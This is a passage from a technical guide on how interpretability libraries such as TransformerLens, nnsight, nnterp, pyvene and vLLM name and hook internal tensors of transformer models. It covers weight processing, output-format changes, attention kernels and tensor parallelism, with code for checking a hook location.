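Returning saved values of `index` and `weights` with the current x freezes the routing instead. To replace one expert's output, an experimenter can compute the original output f_e(x) from that expert's slices of the two tensors, subtract it from the new output, and add w_e times the difference to the module's result.

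The other remedy is to restore separate modules. LLM Compressor, a library for making models smaller, does this for Llama 4 by unpacking the combined tensor into one module per expert. Ordinary hooks work on these modules, but each module's input already includes the routing weight.

### hook_pre and hook_post in expert layers

In a dense model, `hook_pre` and `hook_post` in TransformerLens refer to neurons. The library's class for MoE layers, `MoEBridge`, redirects both names to the boundary of the whole layer:

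| Name | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_pre` | gate before the nonlinearity, 14,336 numbers | layer input, 4,096 numbers |
| `hook_post` | neuron activations, 14,336 numbers | total output, 4,096 numbers |

Setting entry 300 of `hook_post` to zero removes neuron 300 in Llama, but in Mixtral it zeroes coordinate 300 of the layer's total output, which combines both active experts. An index above 4,095 would raise an error in Mixtral, but a loop over the first 1,000 "neurons" runs normally and returns plausible effects. Zeroing the whole tensor doesn't reveal the mistake either, because it removes the MLP's contribution in both models.

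In an MoE layer, `hook_post` therefore gives the same tensor as `hook_mlp_out` does by default. Neuron-level work has to use the activations inside individual experts.

`MoEBridge` also has a hook that captures router scores when the underlying layer returns them with its output. The layer has already used the scores by then, so replacing them at the hook can't change that layer's routing. *nnterp* supports Mixtral and Qwen3's MoE models through its standard MLP input and output, but in 2025 it still listed access to router logits as future work.

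## How interpretability libraries name these locations

`hook_post` means different things in Llama and Mixtral because TransformerLens maps names to tensors separately for each model. Libraries name locations in three main ways. TransformerLens 1 and 2 reimplemented every model in a single code base with hooks built in. TransformerLens 3 wraps the original Hugging Face model and translates its own names into module paths. nnsight, nnterp and pyvene work on the original modules, with or without renaming them.

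Suppose an experimenter wants the residual stream leaving block 5. The name to use in each library is:

```
                     GPT-2                            Llama
TransformerLens 2    blocks.5.hook_resid_post         same
TransformerLens 3    blocks.5.hook_out                same
nnsight              model.transformer.h[5].output    model.model.layers[5].output
nnterp               model.layers_output[5]           same
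pyvene               layer 5, block_output            same
```

These names all refer to the tensor that Hugging Face lists as `hidden_states[6]`, which has 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. TransformerLens 2 can return different values because it processes the weights when it loads a model. Each library uses a different method to find the tensor from its name, and that method determines which other locations the library can offer.

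### One code base for every model

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team because he was frustrated with the open-source tools then available. According to the TransformerLens README, Anthropic's Garcon tool inspired the library's core features. *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* describes the original model class, `HookedTransformer`, as a full transformer with a `HookPoint` on every interesting activation.

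A `HookPoint` is a PyTorch module that returns its input unchanged. It does no computation, but PyTorch can attach hooks to it because it is a module. Placing one in the middle of a forward function therefore turns an inner variable into a module boundary. In outline, the older block code does this:

```
resid_mid  = hook_resid_mid(resid_pre + attention output)
resid_post = hook_resid_post(resid_mid + MLP output)
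```

The block uses the value that `hook_resid_mid` returns both as the MLP's input and in the final sum, so replacing that value patches resid_mid correctly. In the request above, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is a `HookPoint` at the end of the library's own block. No Hugging Face module is involved, and the same block code runs for GPT-2 and Llama.

This approach gives the experimenter uniform names and hooks anywhere in the computation, but someone has to fit each new architecture into the shared implementation. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls this the biggest difficulty with versions 1 and 2, and says version 2.0 covered about two dozen model families at release. Any difference from the Hugging Face version could also introduce a bug. Some models don't fit the shared implementation, such as Command A, which rotates queries and keys in only some of its layers.

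### Wrapping the original model

TransformerLens 3, released on 17 April 2026, introduced `TransformerBridge`, which keeps Hugging Face's implementation of a model and adds an *adapter*, code that records which module plays which standard role. The release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. By June, the README listed support for more than 50 architecture families.

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026) shows how the translation works. The adapter splits a name at its dots, looks up each part and joins the results. With Hugging Face's module names for Llama, the query projection in block 5 resolves like this:

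```
blocks    →  model.layers
5         →  5
attn      →  self_attn
q         →  q_proj

blocks.5.attn.q  →  model.layers.5.self_attn.q_proj
```

To locate the residual stream after block 5, the adapter needs only the first two steps. These give `model.layers.5` in Llama and `transformer.h.5` in GPT-2, and `hook_out` is the hook on that module's output.

GPT-2 has no `q_proj` module because a single projection computes queries, keys and values. For such models, TransformerLens uses an attention class that splits the projection into three and puts hooks on each part. A name can therefore refer to a module that TransformerLens created and that doesn't exist in the original model.

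Larson expects the adapter approach to make new models easier to add, since each architecture needs one mapping instead of a new implementation. He is also building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft adapters from a model's Hugging Face architecture name. A wrong entry in a mapping can attach a hook to the wrong location without changing the model's predictions, so matching logits would not be enough to validate a draft.

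Libraries that wrap models still need to rewrite parts of them to reach some locations. Hugging Face's attention code computes post-rotary keys and attention scores as inner variables, which a wrapper around the module can't reach. The TransformerLens component reference describes an attention class for rotary models that recomputes attention step by step so that hooks can fire on these tensors. The basic attention class instead calls the original module, which preserves Hugging Face's exact result but allows hooks only on the module's input and output. The adapter chooses which class to use.

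The original Hugging Face code also still runs the loop over layers. As a result, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists a `start_at_layer` argument for starting a run partway through the model, but using it raises an error. Stopping early with `stop_at_layer` does work.

The same limitation could affect patches at resid_mid. The bridge maps `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, where a replacement should change only the MLP's input, as with an ordinary pre-hook on GPT-2's `ln_2`. But the block class's documentation describes changes to Hugging Face's blocks that insert hooks at the older positions, so this may not apply. An experimenter can test this by setting the MLP output to zero and overwriting `hook_resid_mid`. If resid_post doesn't change, the replacement reached only the MLP's input.

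TransformerLens has not necessarily tested all 9,000 models in the coverage figures. Its `check_model_support` function reports separately whether the library supports a model and whether the library has verified that the model works.

### Direct access with nnsight

nnsight wraps a model in a tracing system that lets users read and change module inputs and outputs without replacing the model's code. It works with any architecture that Hugging Face provides and keeps the original behaviour. *nnterp* contrasts this with TransformerLens 2, which had uniform names but could differ numerically from the original and couldn't use optimisations specific to an architecture.

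The disadvantage is that the names and output formats also come from Hugging Face. A script that reads `model.transformer.h[5].output` works on GPT-2 but raises an error on Llama, where the list of blocks is at `model.model.layers`. That error is easy to notice, but changes in the output format can be harder to detect.

In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, Llama and Qwen blocks began returning a tensor instead of a tuple. Many scripts used `output[0]` to get the stream out of the tuple. On a tensor, `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. A line that reads the last token's vector then returns something else:

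```
output[0][:, -1]

tuple     last token's vector for every prompt                      [batch, 4096]
tensor    last coordinate of every token in the first prompt        [position]
```

Adding a steering vector to `output[0]` is worse because it raises no error and the result looks normal. Before the change, this steered every prompt in the batch, but now it steers only the first. The old and new behaviors are identical for a batch of one, so a test on a single prompt would pass. According to *nnterp*, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

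nnsight can also reach inner variables through a feature that exposes the operations in a model's source code. This makes attention probabilities available without a rewritten attention class, though a new Hugging Face release that renames a variable can break the access.

### Renaming with nnterp

Clément Dumas built nnterp on top of nnsight to give the modules the same names in every model. When it loads a model, it applies renaming rules such as these:

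```
GPT-2    transformer.h       →  model.layers  →  layers
         attn                →  self_attn
         transformer.ln_f    →  ln_final

Llama    model.layers        →  layers
```

Both models then have the list `layers`, and each layer has a `self_attn` and an `mlp`. The original names still work. nnterp's *Documentation* also describes a `ModuleAccessor` class that offers the standard names on an ordinary Hugging Face model and returns PyTorch modules, so users can attach plain PyTorch hooks without nnsight.

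Renaming alone wouldn't fix the problem with tuples, since `layers[5].output` is still whatever the block returns. nnterp therefore adds accessors that always read or set the tensor itself:

```
layers_input[5]        layers_output[5]
attentions_input[5]    attentions_output[5]
mlps_input[5]          mlps_output[5]
```

For block 5 in either model, `layers_output[5]` accesses the renamed block, extracts the residual stream if the output is a tuple, and returns a tensor of shape [batch, position, d_model]. The other accessors are less uniform because they return a module's output, whatever it represents. In Gemma 2, one of nnterp's tested models, `attentions_output` is the value before the normalisation that produces the attention contribution. In BLOOM, another tested model, the MLP module returns the whole residual stream, so a simple renaming would make `mlps_output[5]` equal to `layers_output[5]`.

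Attention probabilities are available at `attention_probabilities[5]` if the user loads the model with `enable_attention_probs=True`, which switches to the slower eager implementation. Queries, keys, values, the MLP's intermediate activations and router logits have no standard names yet, and *nnterp* lists them as future work. Users can still reach Llama's queries through the module's original path, such as `model.layers[5].self_attn.q_proj.output`, but that path does not work on GPT-2.

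The nnterp paper is inconsistent about how many architecture families the library covers. The abstract gives 16, with more than 50 model variants, while the body gives 21. An appendix lists 26 Hugging Face model classes, four of which still lacked full support for attention probabilities. Pythia, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 are not on the list. For an unlisted model, the user can supply the names of its layers, attention module, MLP and final normalisation in a `RenameConfig`. This is enough if the model's modules are arranged in the usual way and only their names differ.

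### Component names and saved interventions in pyvene

pyvene also runs the original model, but the experimenter describes the intervention as data before running it. This example sets the stream leaving block 5 of GPT-2 small to zero:

```python
pv_model = pv.IntervenableModel({
    "layer": 5,
    "component": "block_output",
    "source_representation": torch.zeros(768),
}, model=gpt2)
```

pyvene's model files map the component name `block_output` to the output of `h[5]` in GPT-2 and of `layers[5]` in Llama. Other names include `block_input`, `attention_output`, `mlp_output` and `query_output`. The name `attention_value_output` refers to the joined z vectors at the input of the output projection, and `head_attention_value_output` separates them by head. Both are easy to confuse with `value_output`, pyvene's name for the values v.

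A user can save the configuration, along with any parameters that the intervention learned, and load it onto the model later. This helps others repeat an experiment because the file records the layer, component and intervention type in a form that code can execute. But the library, not the file, defines which module each component name refers to. If a later version of pyvene maps `mlp_activation` in Llama to the product instead of the activated gate, an old file will still run but will change a different tensor. Using a full module path instead of the component name avoids this, but ties the file to Hugging Face's module names.

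### Old names, new names and overrides

TransformerLens 3 uses `hook_in` and `hook_out` for the input and output of every component, so the block's `hook_resid_post` is now `hook_out`. The old names still work as aliases. `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` and `blocks.5.hook_out` therefore refer to the same location, and adding a steering vector at both would apply it twice.

TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about when the old names work. The TransformerLens 3 migration guide presents both old and new names as valid on any bridge, but the hooks guide lists the old names only for compatibility mode, which also processes the weights by default. The new names should work either way. A script that needs the old names can call `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)`, which turns on the aliases without processing the weights.

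Larson describes the aliases as temporary and says they may be removed in version 4.0. Published data will keep using the old names. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features that researchers have extracted from models, lists the location of one Gemma 2 9B dictionary as `blocks.8.hook_resid_post`. If the aliases are removed, anyone using that dictionary will have to know that the name means the output of block 8.

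An alias is only a pointer, and an adapter can change where it points. The block class has a default table with entries such as:

```
hook_attn_out    →  attn.hook_out
hook_resid_mid   →  ln2.hook_in
hook_mlp_out     →  mlp.hook_out
```

An adapter can replace these entries by passing `hook_alias_overrides` when it creates a block. The earlier example uses this setting to redirect `hook_attn_out` to `ln1_post.hook_out`.

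OLMo 2 shows why overrides are necessary. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module*, the adapter assigns `ln1` to the normalisation after attention and `ln2` to the one after the MLP. The default aliases assume that both come before their components. Without overrides, three of the names would be wrong:

```
                  default alias                            correct location in OLMo 2
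hook_attn_out     attn.hook_out, before normalisation      ln1.hook_out
hook_resid_mid    ln2.hook_in, the MLP module output       mlp.hook_in
hook_mlp_out      mlp.hook_out, before normalisation       ln2.hook_out
```

The error in `hook_resid_mid` would be the most serious, because the name would return the MLP's unnormalised output instead of the residual stream. Both tensors have d_model numbers per token. The adapter's description explains the unusual order of the normalisations but doesn't list the adapter's overrides, so a user of this model should compare the cached tensors before relying on these aliases.

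Defaults can also change between releases. An earlier copy of TransformerLens' block reference maps `hook_mlp_in` to `mlp.hook_in`, which in Llama is the normalised input to the MLP. A later alias table omits the entry, and the bridge reference places `hook_mlp_in` on the residual stream before normalisation, as an optional hook turned on with `set_use_hook_mlp_in()`. A mean saved at the first location would be wrong for the second, because the two tensors differ in scale.

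### Models without the expected parts

Some models have no module for a standard component. OPT, a family of models Meta released in 2022, has an ordinary two-matrix MLP, but its projections, `fc1` and `fc2`, sit directly in the block, so there is no MLP module to attach a hook to.

TransformerLens fills the gap with a placeholder called `SymbolicBridge`. The placeholder gives the projections their usual names:

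```
blocks.5.mlp.in    →  fc1 of block 5
blocks.5.mlp.out   →  fc2 of block 5
```

The placeholder never runs, and calling it raises an error. So a hook on the output of `mlp` as a whole can't fire unless the adapter redirects the name. The MLP output is the output of `fc2`, at `mlp.out.hook_out`. The neuron activations are the input to `fc2`, as in GPT-2.

nnterp also lists OPT among its tested models, although its standard layout includes an `mlp` module in every layer. Before using `mlps_input` or `mlps_output` on OPT, an experimenter should print the module that nnterp has given this name. If it is `fc2`, `mlps_output` is the MLP output as usual, but `mlps_input` contains neuron activations.

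Some models, such as Mamba, have no attention. Each Mamba block instead contains a *mixer*, which carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates at every token. TransformerLens' experimental Mamba blocks keep `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post` but replace the attention and MLP names with `hook_mixer_in` and `hook_mixer_out`. Inside the mixer, the hook on the convolution's output fires while the model processes the prompt. It doesn't fire while the model generates with a stored state, because Hugging Face's code then bypasses the convolution module.

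Hybrid models have attention in only some layers. On these models, TransformerLens' `QK` property stacks the combined query and key matrices of just those layers, so a matrix's position in the stack may not match its layer number. For example, if the first two layers with attention are layers 3 and 7, entry 1 of the stack belongs to layer 7. The method `QK_for_attn_layers()` returns the original layer numbers along with the matrices.

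### The names side by side

The following table uses block 5 of a Llama-style model. TransformerLens names need the prefix `blocks.5.`, and nnsight paths need the prefix `model.model.layers[5].`. A dash means the library has no standard name for the location.

| Location | TransformerLens 1 and 2 | TransformerLens 3 | nnterp | pyvene | nnsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | `hook_resid_pre` | `hook_in` | `layers_input[5]` | `block_input` | `input` |
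| normalised input to attention | `ln1.hook_normalized` | `ln1.hook_out` | `attentions_input[5]` | `attention_input` | `input_layernorm.output` |
| projected query | `attn.hook_q` | `attn.q.hook_out` | — | `query_output` | `self_attn.q_proj.output` |
| projected key | `attn.hook_k` | `attn.k.hook_out` | — | `key_output` | `self_attn.k_proj.output` |
| value | `attn.hook_v` | `attn.v.hook_out` | — | `value_output` | `self_attn.v_proj.output` |
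| post-rotary query and key | `attn.hook_rot_q`, `attn.hook_rot_k` | same | — | — | inner variables |
| attention scores | `attn.hook_attn_scores` | same | — | — | inner variable |
| attention pattern | `attn.hook_pattern` | same | `attention_probabilities[5]` | — | inner variable |
| z | `attn.hook_z` | `attn.o.hook_in` | — | `attention_value_output` | `self_attn.o_proj.input` |
| head result | `attn.hook_result` | — | — | — | — |
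| attention module output | `hook_attn_out` | `attn.hook_out` | `attentions_output[5]` | `attention_output` | `self_attn.output` |
| resid_mid | `hook_resid_mid` | `ln2.hook_in` | — | — | `post_attention_layernorm.input` |
| gate before the nonlinearity | `mlp.hook_pre` | `mlp.gate.hook_out` | — | — | `mlp.gate_proj.output` |
| gate after the nonlinearity | — | — | — | `mlp_activation` | `mlp.act_fn.output` |
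| up branch | `mlp.hook_pre_linear` | `mlp.in.hook_out` | — | — | `mlp.up_proj.output` |
| neuron activations | `mlp.hook_post` | `mlp.out.hook_in` | — | — | `mlp.down_proj.input` |
| MLP module output | `hook_mlp_out` | `mlp.hook_out` | `mlps_output[5]` | `mlp_output` | `mlp.output` |
| resid_post | `hook_resid_post` | `hook_out` | `layers_output[5]` | `block_output` | `output` |

A tensor marked with a dash is usually still accessible. nnterp and pyvene users can use the Hugging Face paths in the last column, and anyone can compute a head result from z. In TransformerLens 3, the three inner MLP names exist for Llama in every mode, but their hooks fire only under the compatibility settings described in the section on gated MLPs.

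For experiments that only read or change the residual stream between blocks, nnterp offers portable names and keeps the original computation. TransformerLens is more convenient for attention scores and post-rotary keys, which otherwise require tracking variable names in Hugging Face's source code. pyvene suits interventions that other people need to load and rerun. For a model that none of the adapters or mappings cover, nnsight needs only a Hugging Face implementation and the correct module path.

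These libraries are changing quickly, so the choice is not permanent. Larson's April announcement lists `n_devices` and `n_ctx` among the loading options that TransformerLens 3 removed, but the later bridge reference includes both again. Larson also plans to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version, so scripts that depend on its inner hooks would need an older release.

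## When the same name returns a different tensor

In GPT-2 small, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` can return different numbers under TransformerLens 2 and TransformerLens 3, even though the model gives every next token the same probability in both. The difference comes from the default settings rather than a bug. By default, TransformerLens 2 rewrites the model's weights when loading them, while TransformerLens 3 does not.

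### How weight processing works

Written as equations, GPT-2's layer normalisation of a stream vector u is:

```
c(u)  = u − mean(u)                       subtract the mean
û     = c(u) / √(mean(c(u)²) + ε)         divide by the standard deviation
LN(u) = û ⊙ g + β                         apply a learned scale and shift
```

The linear layer that follows can absorb the shift β as well as the scale g. TransformerLens' *further comments* gives the algebra, here for a layer with matrix W and bias b:

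```
LN(u) W + b = (û ⊙ g + β) W + b
            = û (diag(g) W) + (β W + b)
```

*Folding* replaces W with diag(g) W and b with β W + b. The normalisation then only has to compute û.

*Centring* changes the residual stream itself. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* takes everything that writes to the stream (the embeddings, W_O, W_out and their biases) and subtracts its mean across the d_model coordinates. Because c is linear, each component now writes c(contribution) instead of its contribution, and the stream becomes:

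```
new stream     = c(embedding) + Σ c(contribution) = c(old stream)
LN(new stream) = LN(old stream)           because c(c(u)) = c(u)
```

Every block therefore computes the same attention patterns and neuron activations as before. The final normalisation also removes the mean, so the logits don't change. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) describes centring as deleting one direction of the residual space. In GPT-2 small, that direction is the vector of 768 ones.

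The argument requires a normalisation that subtracts the mean before every component that reads the stream. RMSNorm doesn't subtract it, as TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/rms_normalization.py* (2026) notes. With g set to 1, β set to 0 and ε ignored, a three-number stream shows the difference:

| Stream | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | (1.22, −1.22, 0) | (1.39, 0.46, 0.93) |
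| centred: (1, −1, 0) | (1.22, −1.22, 0) | (1.22, −1.22, 0) |

Centring is therefore valid for GPT-2 and Pythia but would change the predictions of Llama, Qwen or Gemma. TransformerLens 2 skips it for RMSNorm models and logs a warning. Folding the scale works with either kind of normalisation if a linear layer follows. In OLMo 2, the normalised vector goes straight into the residual stream, so TransformerLens turns off both centring and folding.

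By default, the library also centres the unembedding matrix, which subtracts the same number from every token's logit at a given position. Probabilities and logit differences stay the same, but a metric based on a single raw logit changes. The library skips this step for models that cap their final logits, because the cap is nonlinear.

The value bias adds a constant to each head's z, and the other step moves that constant into the output bias. In gpt-oss, the attention sink makes the added amount vary, so this step isn't valid and users should pass `fold_value_biases=False`.

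In GPT-2, the four steps together have these effects:

| Location | Value after processing |
|---|---|
| resid_pre, resid_mid, resid_post | mean subtracted |
| normalised input | û instead of û ⊙ g + β |
| queries, keys, attention pattern | unchanged |
| values, z | one constant vector per head subtracted |
| attention output, MLP output | mean subtracted |
| neuron activations, before and after GELU | unchanged |
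| logits | one constant per position subtracted |

These equivalences hold for the unedited model, but an intervention can break them. Zeroing a head's z removes the value-bias constant in raw GPT-2 but not in processed GPT-2, where the constant is in the output bias. Zeroing the same head at `hook_z` can therefore produce different predictions in the two models.

### Which loader does what

| How the user loads the model | Weights |
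|---|---|
| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, versions 2 and 3 | processed |
| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing` | raw |
| `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers` | raw |
| the same, then `enable_compatibility_mode()` | processed |
| the same, then `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` | raw |

An old script still reads the same tensor after the library is upgraded to version 3, since the older class keeps its defaults. The tensor changes when someone ports the script to the new loader. A quick test for GPT-2 is to average resid_post over its 768 coordinates. The result is close to zero at every token if the weights are centred.

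TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that the processing overwrites the weights and that users shouldn't run it twice. Recovering the raw weights requires reloading the model. Centring the unembedding causes most of the difference between the processed logits and Hugging Face's. The guide attributes this difference to folding, which changes the logits only by rounding.

Some analyses, such as attributing a logit to components, depend on folding the final normalisation's scale g into the unembedding. With raw weights, the token's unembedding vector lacks g, so the attribution is wrong. Turning on weight processing or multiplying the vector by g corrects this.

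Rewriting the weights also changes the rounding in 16-bit formats, and TransformerLens recommends its no-processing loader for these formats. Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding because a tiny error can switch a token to another expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports errors in Mixtral's logits with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision, and advises skipping the processing or using a more precise format.

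### Saved steering vectors and autoencoders

A steering vector taken from raw GPT-2 still gives the right prediction when added to processed GPT-2. The vector may have a nonzero mean, but the next normalisation removes it. A vector taken from processed GPT-2 also gives the right prediction when added to raw GPT-2.

Trouble starts when the experimenter rescales the vector to a fixed length, because the mean counts towards the length:

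```
|v|² = |c(v)|² + d_model · mean(v)²
```

Suppose the raw vector is (3, 1, 2), so the centred vector is (1, −1, 0). If both are rescaled to length 10, the raw vector's length falls to 3.8 when the model subtracts its mean, while the centred vector's length stays at 10. The same nominal strength therefore produces a much weaker intervention with the raw vector. Centring every vector before rescaling it removes this discrepancy.

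Saved averages of z are less safe to reuse. An average from raw GPT-2 includes the value-bias constant. The processed model's output bias already contains that constant, so using the average for mean ablation there adds it a second time.

*Sparse autoencoders* are small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. A typical one computes the strength of feature i from the stream r with an encoder vector e_i. Suppose someone trained it on centred activations and now runs it on raw ones, whose mean at a given token is m:

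```
trained on   ReLU(c(r) · e_i + b_i)
now gets     ReLU(c(r) · e_i + m · sum(e_i) + b_i)
```

The extra term differs between features and between tokens. With 768 coordinates, a mean of 0.5 and encoder entries that average 0.01, it is 3.84, which could easily activate an inactive feature. Training the autoencoder on centred vectors does nothing to keep this term small. The symptoms are poor reconstructions and features that activate on unrelated text.

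The remedy is to subtract the mean before encoding and add it back after decoding:

```python
mean = resid.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
reconstruction = sae(resid - mean) + mean
```

A processed model's stream no longer contains m, so an autoencoder trained on raw activations can't be repaired this way and needs the raw weights instead. The Gemma 2 9B dictionary on Neuronpedia doesn't have this problem, because the library never centres an RMSNorm model.

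### A tuple that became a tensor

The change to Llama and Qwen blocks in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library affects plain PyTorch hooks as well as nnsight. With eight prompts of 20 tokens in Llama 3 8B, the same lines give different results before and after it:

| Expression | Block returns a tuple | Block returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | whole stream, [8, 20, 4096] | first prompt's stream, [20, 4096] |
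| `output[0].mean(dim=1)` | one average vector per prompt, [8, 4096] | one number per token, [20] |
| `output[0][3]` | prompt 3, [20, 4096] | token 3 of the first prompt, [4096] |
| `output[0][3, -1]` | last token of prompt 3, [4096] | last coordinate of token 3, one number |

None of these lines raises an error. A wrong shape often causes an error later, for instance in a probe that takes 4,096 numbers as input. But averaging `output[0][3]` over all remaining axes gives a single number whether the shape is right or wrong, so that mistake can reach the results.

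Deleting every `[0]` is not a safe fix, because Hugging Face's Llama attention module still returns a tuple. It is better to handle both formats and check the shape:

```python
stream = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
assert stream.shape == (n_prompts, n_tokens, d_model)
```

Clément Dumas built similar checks into *nnterp*. When the library loads a model, it tests the shapes of module outputs, whether attention weights sum to 1, whether interventions change the output, and whether skipping layers preserves causality. He says these tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day. He describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees. Some errors would still pass, such as mistaking the output of BLOOM's MLP module for the MLP's contribution.

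### Two definitions of resid_mid in one library

Documentation can also attach a name to the wrong tensor. As noted earlier, the TransformerLens model-structure guide equates `hook_resid_mid` with `attn.hook_out`. The library's class reference correctly maps it to `ln2.hook_in`. In GPT-2, the two tensors differ by `resid_pre`.

Someone who follows the guide and writes a saved resid_mid to `attn.hook_out` counts the stream twice:

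```
new resid_mid = resid_pre + saved resid_mid
```

Patching a run with its own saved value exposes the error, because a correct patch of this kind leaves the logits unchanged.

The guide has a similar problem with `hook_mlp_in`. It lists the name under both `mlp.hook_in`, which has d_model numbers per token (768 in GPT-2 small), and `mlp.hook_pre`, which has one number per neuron for each token (3,072 in GPT-2 small).

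The installed code takes precedence over either page. `bridge.blocks[5].hook_aliases` shows the block's alias table, and TransformerLens also has a method, `bridge.block_hooks(5)`, that lists the hook names available on that block. For GPT-2, a numerical comparison settles the matter:

```python
pre  = cache["blocks.5.hook_in"]
attn = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_out"]
mid  = cache["blocks.5.ln2.hook_in"]
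torch.allclose(mid, pre + attn, atol=1e-4)    # True
```

### Attention kernels that never form the pattern

A *kernel* is a routine that runs on the GPU. Fast attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, avoid storing the attention pattern because its size grows with the square of the prompt's length. In Llama 3 8B, one layer's patterns for an 8,192-token prompt would take 4.3 GB at 16 bits per number.

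The kernel instead goes through the keys in chunks. For each query it keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials (l) and a running weighted sum of values (o). For a chunk with scores s_j and values v_j, the update is:

```
m' = max(m, largest s_j)
l' = l · exp(m − m') + Σ_j exp(s_j − m')
o' = o · exp(m − m') + Σ_j exp(s_j − m') v_j
```

After the last chunk, z is o / l. The attention weight of token j would be exp(s_j − m) / l, but the final l is available only at the end, when the kernel has already discarded most of the scores.

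Usually the tensor is missing or the hook doesn't run, so ablating the attention pattern has no effect. In Hugging Face's library, loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` restores access to the pattern. The baseline run should use the same setting, since the eager implementation rounds differently from the one it replaces.

An experimenter who has the post-rotary queries and keys can recover the attention pattern without eager attention by computing the scores, applying the model's mask and any cap or sink, and taking the softmax. Some edits also work without eager attention. In kernels that accept custom masks, an additive mask of minus infinity hides a token from a query. Subtracting A_ij v_j from z removes a token's contribution without redistributing its weight.

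### vLLM returns the stream in two parts

Serving engines are programs that run models quickly for many users at once, and they rearrange the computation further. In the Llama code of vLLM, each normalisation module also performs the residual addition that comes before it. Leaving out the positions argument, a block after the first does this:

```
hidden, residual = input_layernorm(hidden, residual)            residual is resid_pre
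hidden           = self_attn(hidden)
hidden, residual = post_attention_layernorm(hidden, residual)   residual is resid_mid
hidden           = mlp(hidden)
return hidden, residual
```

The block therefore returns the MLP output and resid_mid, and their sum is resid_post. vLLM performs that addition in the next block's first normalisation, so a hook has to compute the sum itself:

```python
resid_post = output[0] + output[1]
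```

The helper that works for Hugging Face's tuples fails here without an error, because `output[0]` is the MLP output. Adding a steering vector to it still works, since the vector ends up in the sum. Zeroing it or replacing it with a copy from another run changes only the MLP's contribution. To replace resid_post completely, a hook can return the new vector as the first part and zeros as the second.

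The inputs also differ in vLLM, where the block's first argument is the tensor of token positions. A pre-hook that treats the first argument as the residual stream will therefore get integers. vLLM also joins the tokens of all running requests along one axis, so index −1 selects only the last token of the last request, not the last token of each prompt.

The hook should compute the sum immediately instead of saving the two parts for later, because fused kernels can write their results over their inputs, which would change the saved tensors. vLLM normally records GPU operations and replays them without running the Python code again, so a hook may run during the recording and never afterwards. The option `enforce_eager=True` turns off this recording and replay.

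vLLM's attention module computes queries, keys and values in one projection, applies the rotation, and passes all three to an attention layer that returns the joined z vectors. The module doesn't return the attention pattern, even in eager mode. However, the rotation is a separate module, so a hook on its output can reach the post-rotary queries and keys, which are inner variables in Hugging Face's code.

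### Splitting a layer across GPUs

Large models often run with *tensor parallelism*, in which several GPUs each hold a slice of every layer's weights. With Llama 3 8B on four GPUs, each GPU has eight of the 32 query heads, two of the eight key-value heads and 3,584 of the 14,336 neurons per layer. A hook runs separately on each GPU:

| Tensor | Numbers per token on each GPU | Contents |
|---|---|---|
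| joined queries, keys and values | 1,024 + 256 + 256 | that GPU's heads |
| joined z vectors | 1,024 | that GPU's eight heads |
| attention output before summing | 4,096 | sum of that GPU's eight head results |
| attention output after summing | 4,096 | complete output, with a copy on every GPU |
| neuron activations | 3,584 | that GPU's neurons |
| MLP output before summing | 4,096 | sum over that GPU's neurons |
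| MLP output after summing | 4,096 | complete output, with a copy on every GPU |

Head and neuron indices restart at 0 on each GPU. Head 13 is at index 5 on the second GPU, and neuron 9,000 is at index 1,832 on the third. A script that zeroes head index 5 on every GPU removes heads 5, 13, 21 and 29.

The attention output is harder to check because its width is 4,096 both before and after summing. vLLM's *fused allreduce gemma rms norm* describes the output projection as producing a partial sum on each GPU, which an operation called *all-reduce* then adds up. Normally, the projection module does this before it returns. But vLLM can also merge the all-reduce with the residual addition and normalisation that follow. According to vLLM, the merged function takes each GPU's partial output and returns the normalised vector and the new stream. In a model that uses this function, a hook on the output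 projection gets only the partial sum.

The difference matters as much for an edit as for a reading. Adding a vector v to the partial sum on all four GPUs adds 4v to the stream. After the all-reduce, the same edit adds v, but it must run on every GPU or their copies of the stream will diverge.

Comparing the tensor across GPUs shows whether it was read before or after the all-reduce, because partial sums generally differ between GPUs and the all-reduce gives every GPU the same result. If the model fits on one GPU, setting `tensor_parallel_size=1` avoids the problem and restores the usual head and neuron numbers.

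## Checking a location and writing it down

A hook on the wrong tensor often returns plausible numbers in the right shape, so it helps to test a location before running an experiment there. Five short checks catch most of the mistakes described so far. Their results are easiest to interpret in float32 with eager attention and no dropout, the settings that TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends for comparing models.

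That guide also suggests starting with a single token, since most adapter bugs show up there. Checks on attention need more than one. With a single token, the softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query and key contain, so mistakes in either have no effect. The code below assumes two batches, each with three prompts of seven tokens, because 3 and 7 are unlikely to match any other dimension of the model. It records three tensors per block in Llama and can replace any of them:

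```python
saved, edits = {}, {}

def watch(name, module):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        saved[name] = x.clone()                    # value before any edit
        if name in edits:
            new = edits[name](x)
            return (new, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else new
    module.register_forward_hook(hook)

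for i, block in enumerate(model.model.layers):
    watch(f"attn{i}", block.self_attn)
    watch(f"mlp{i}", block.mlp)
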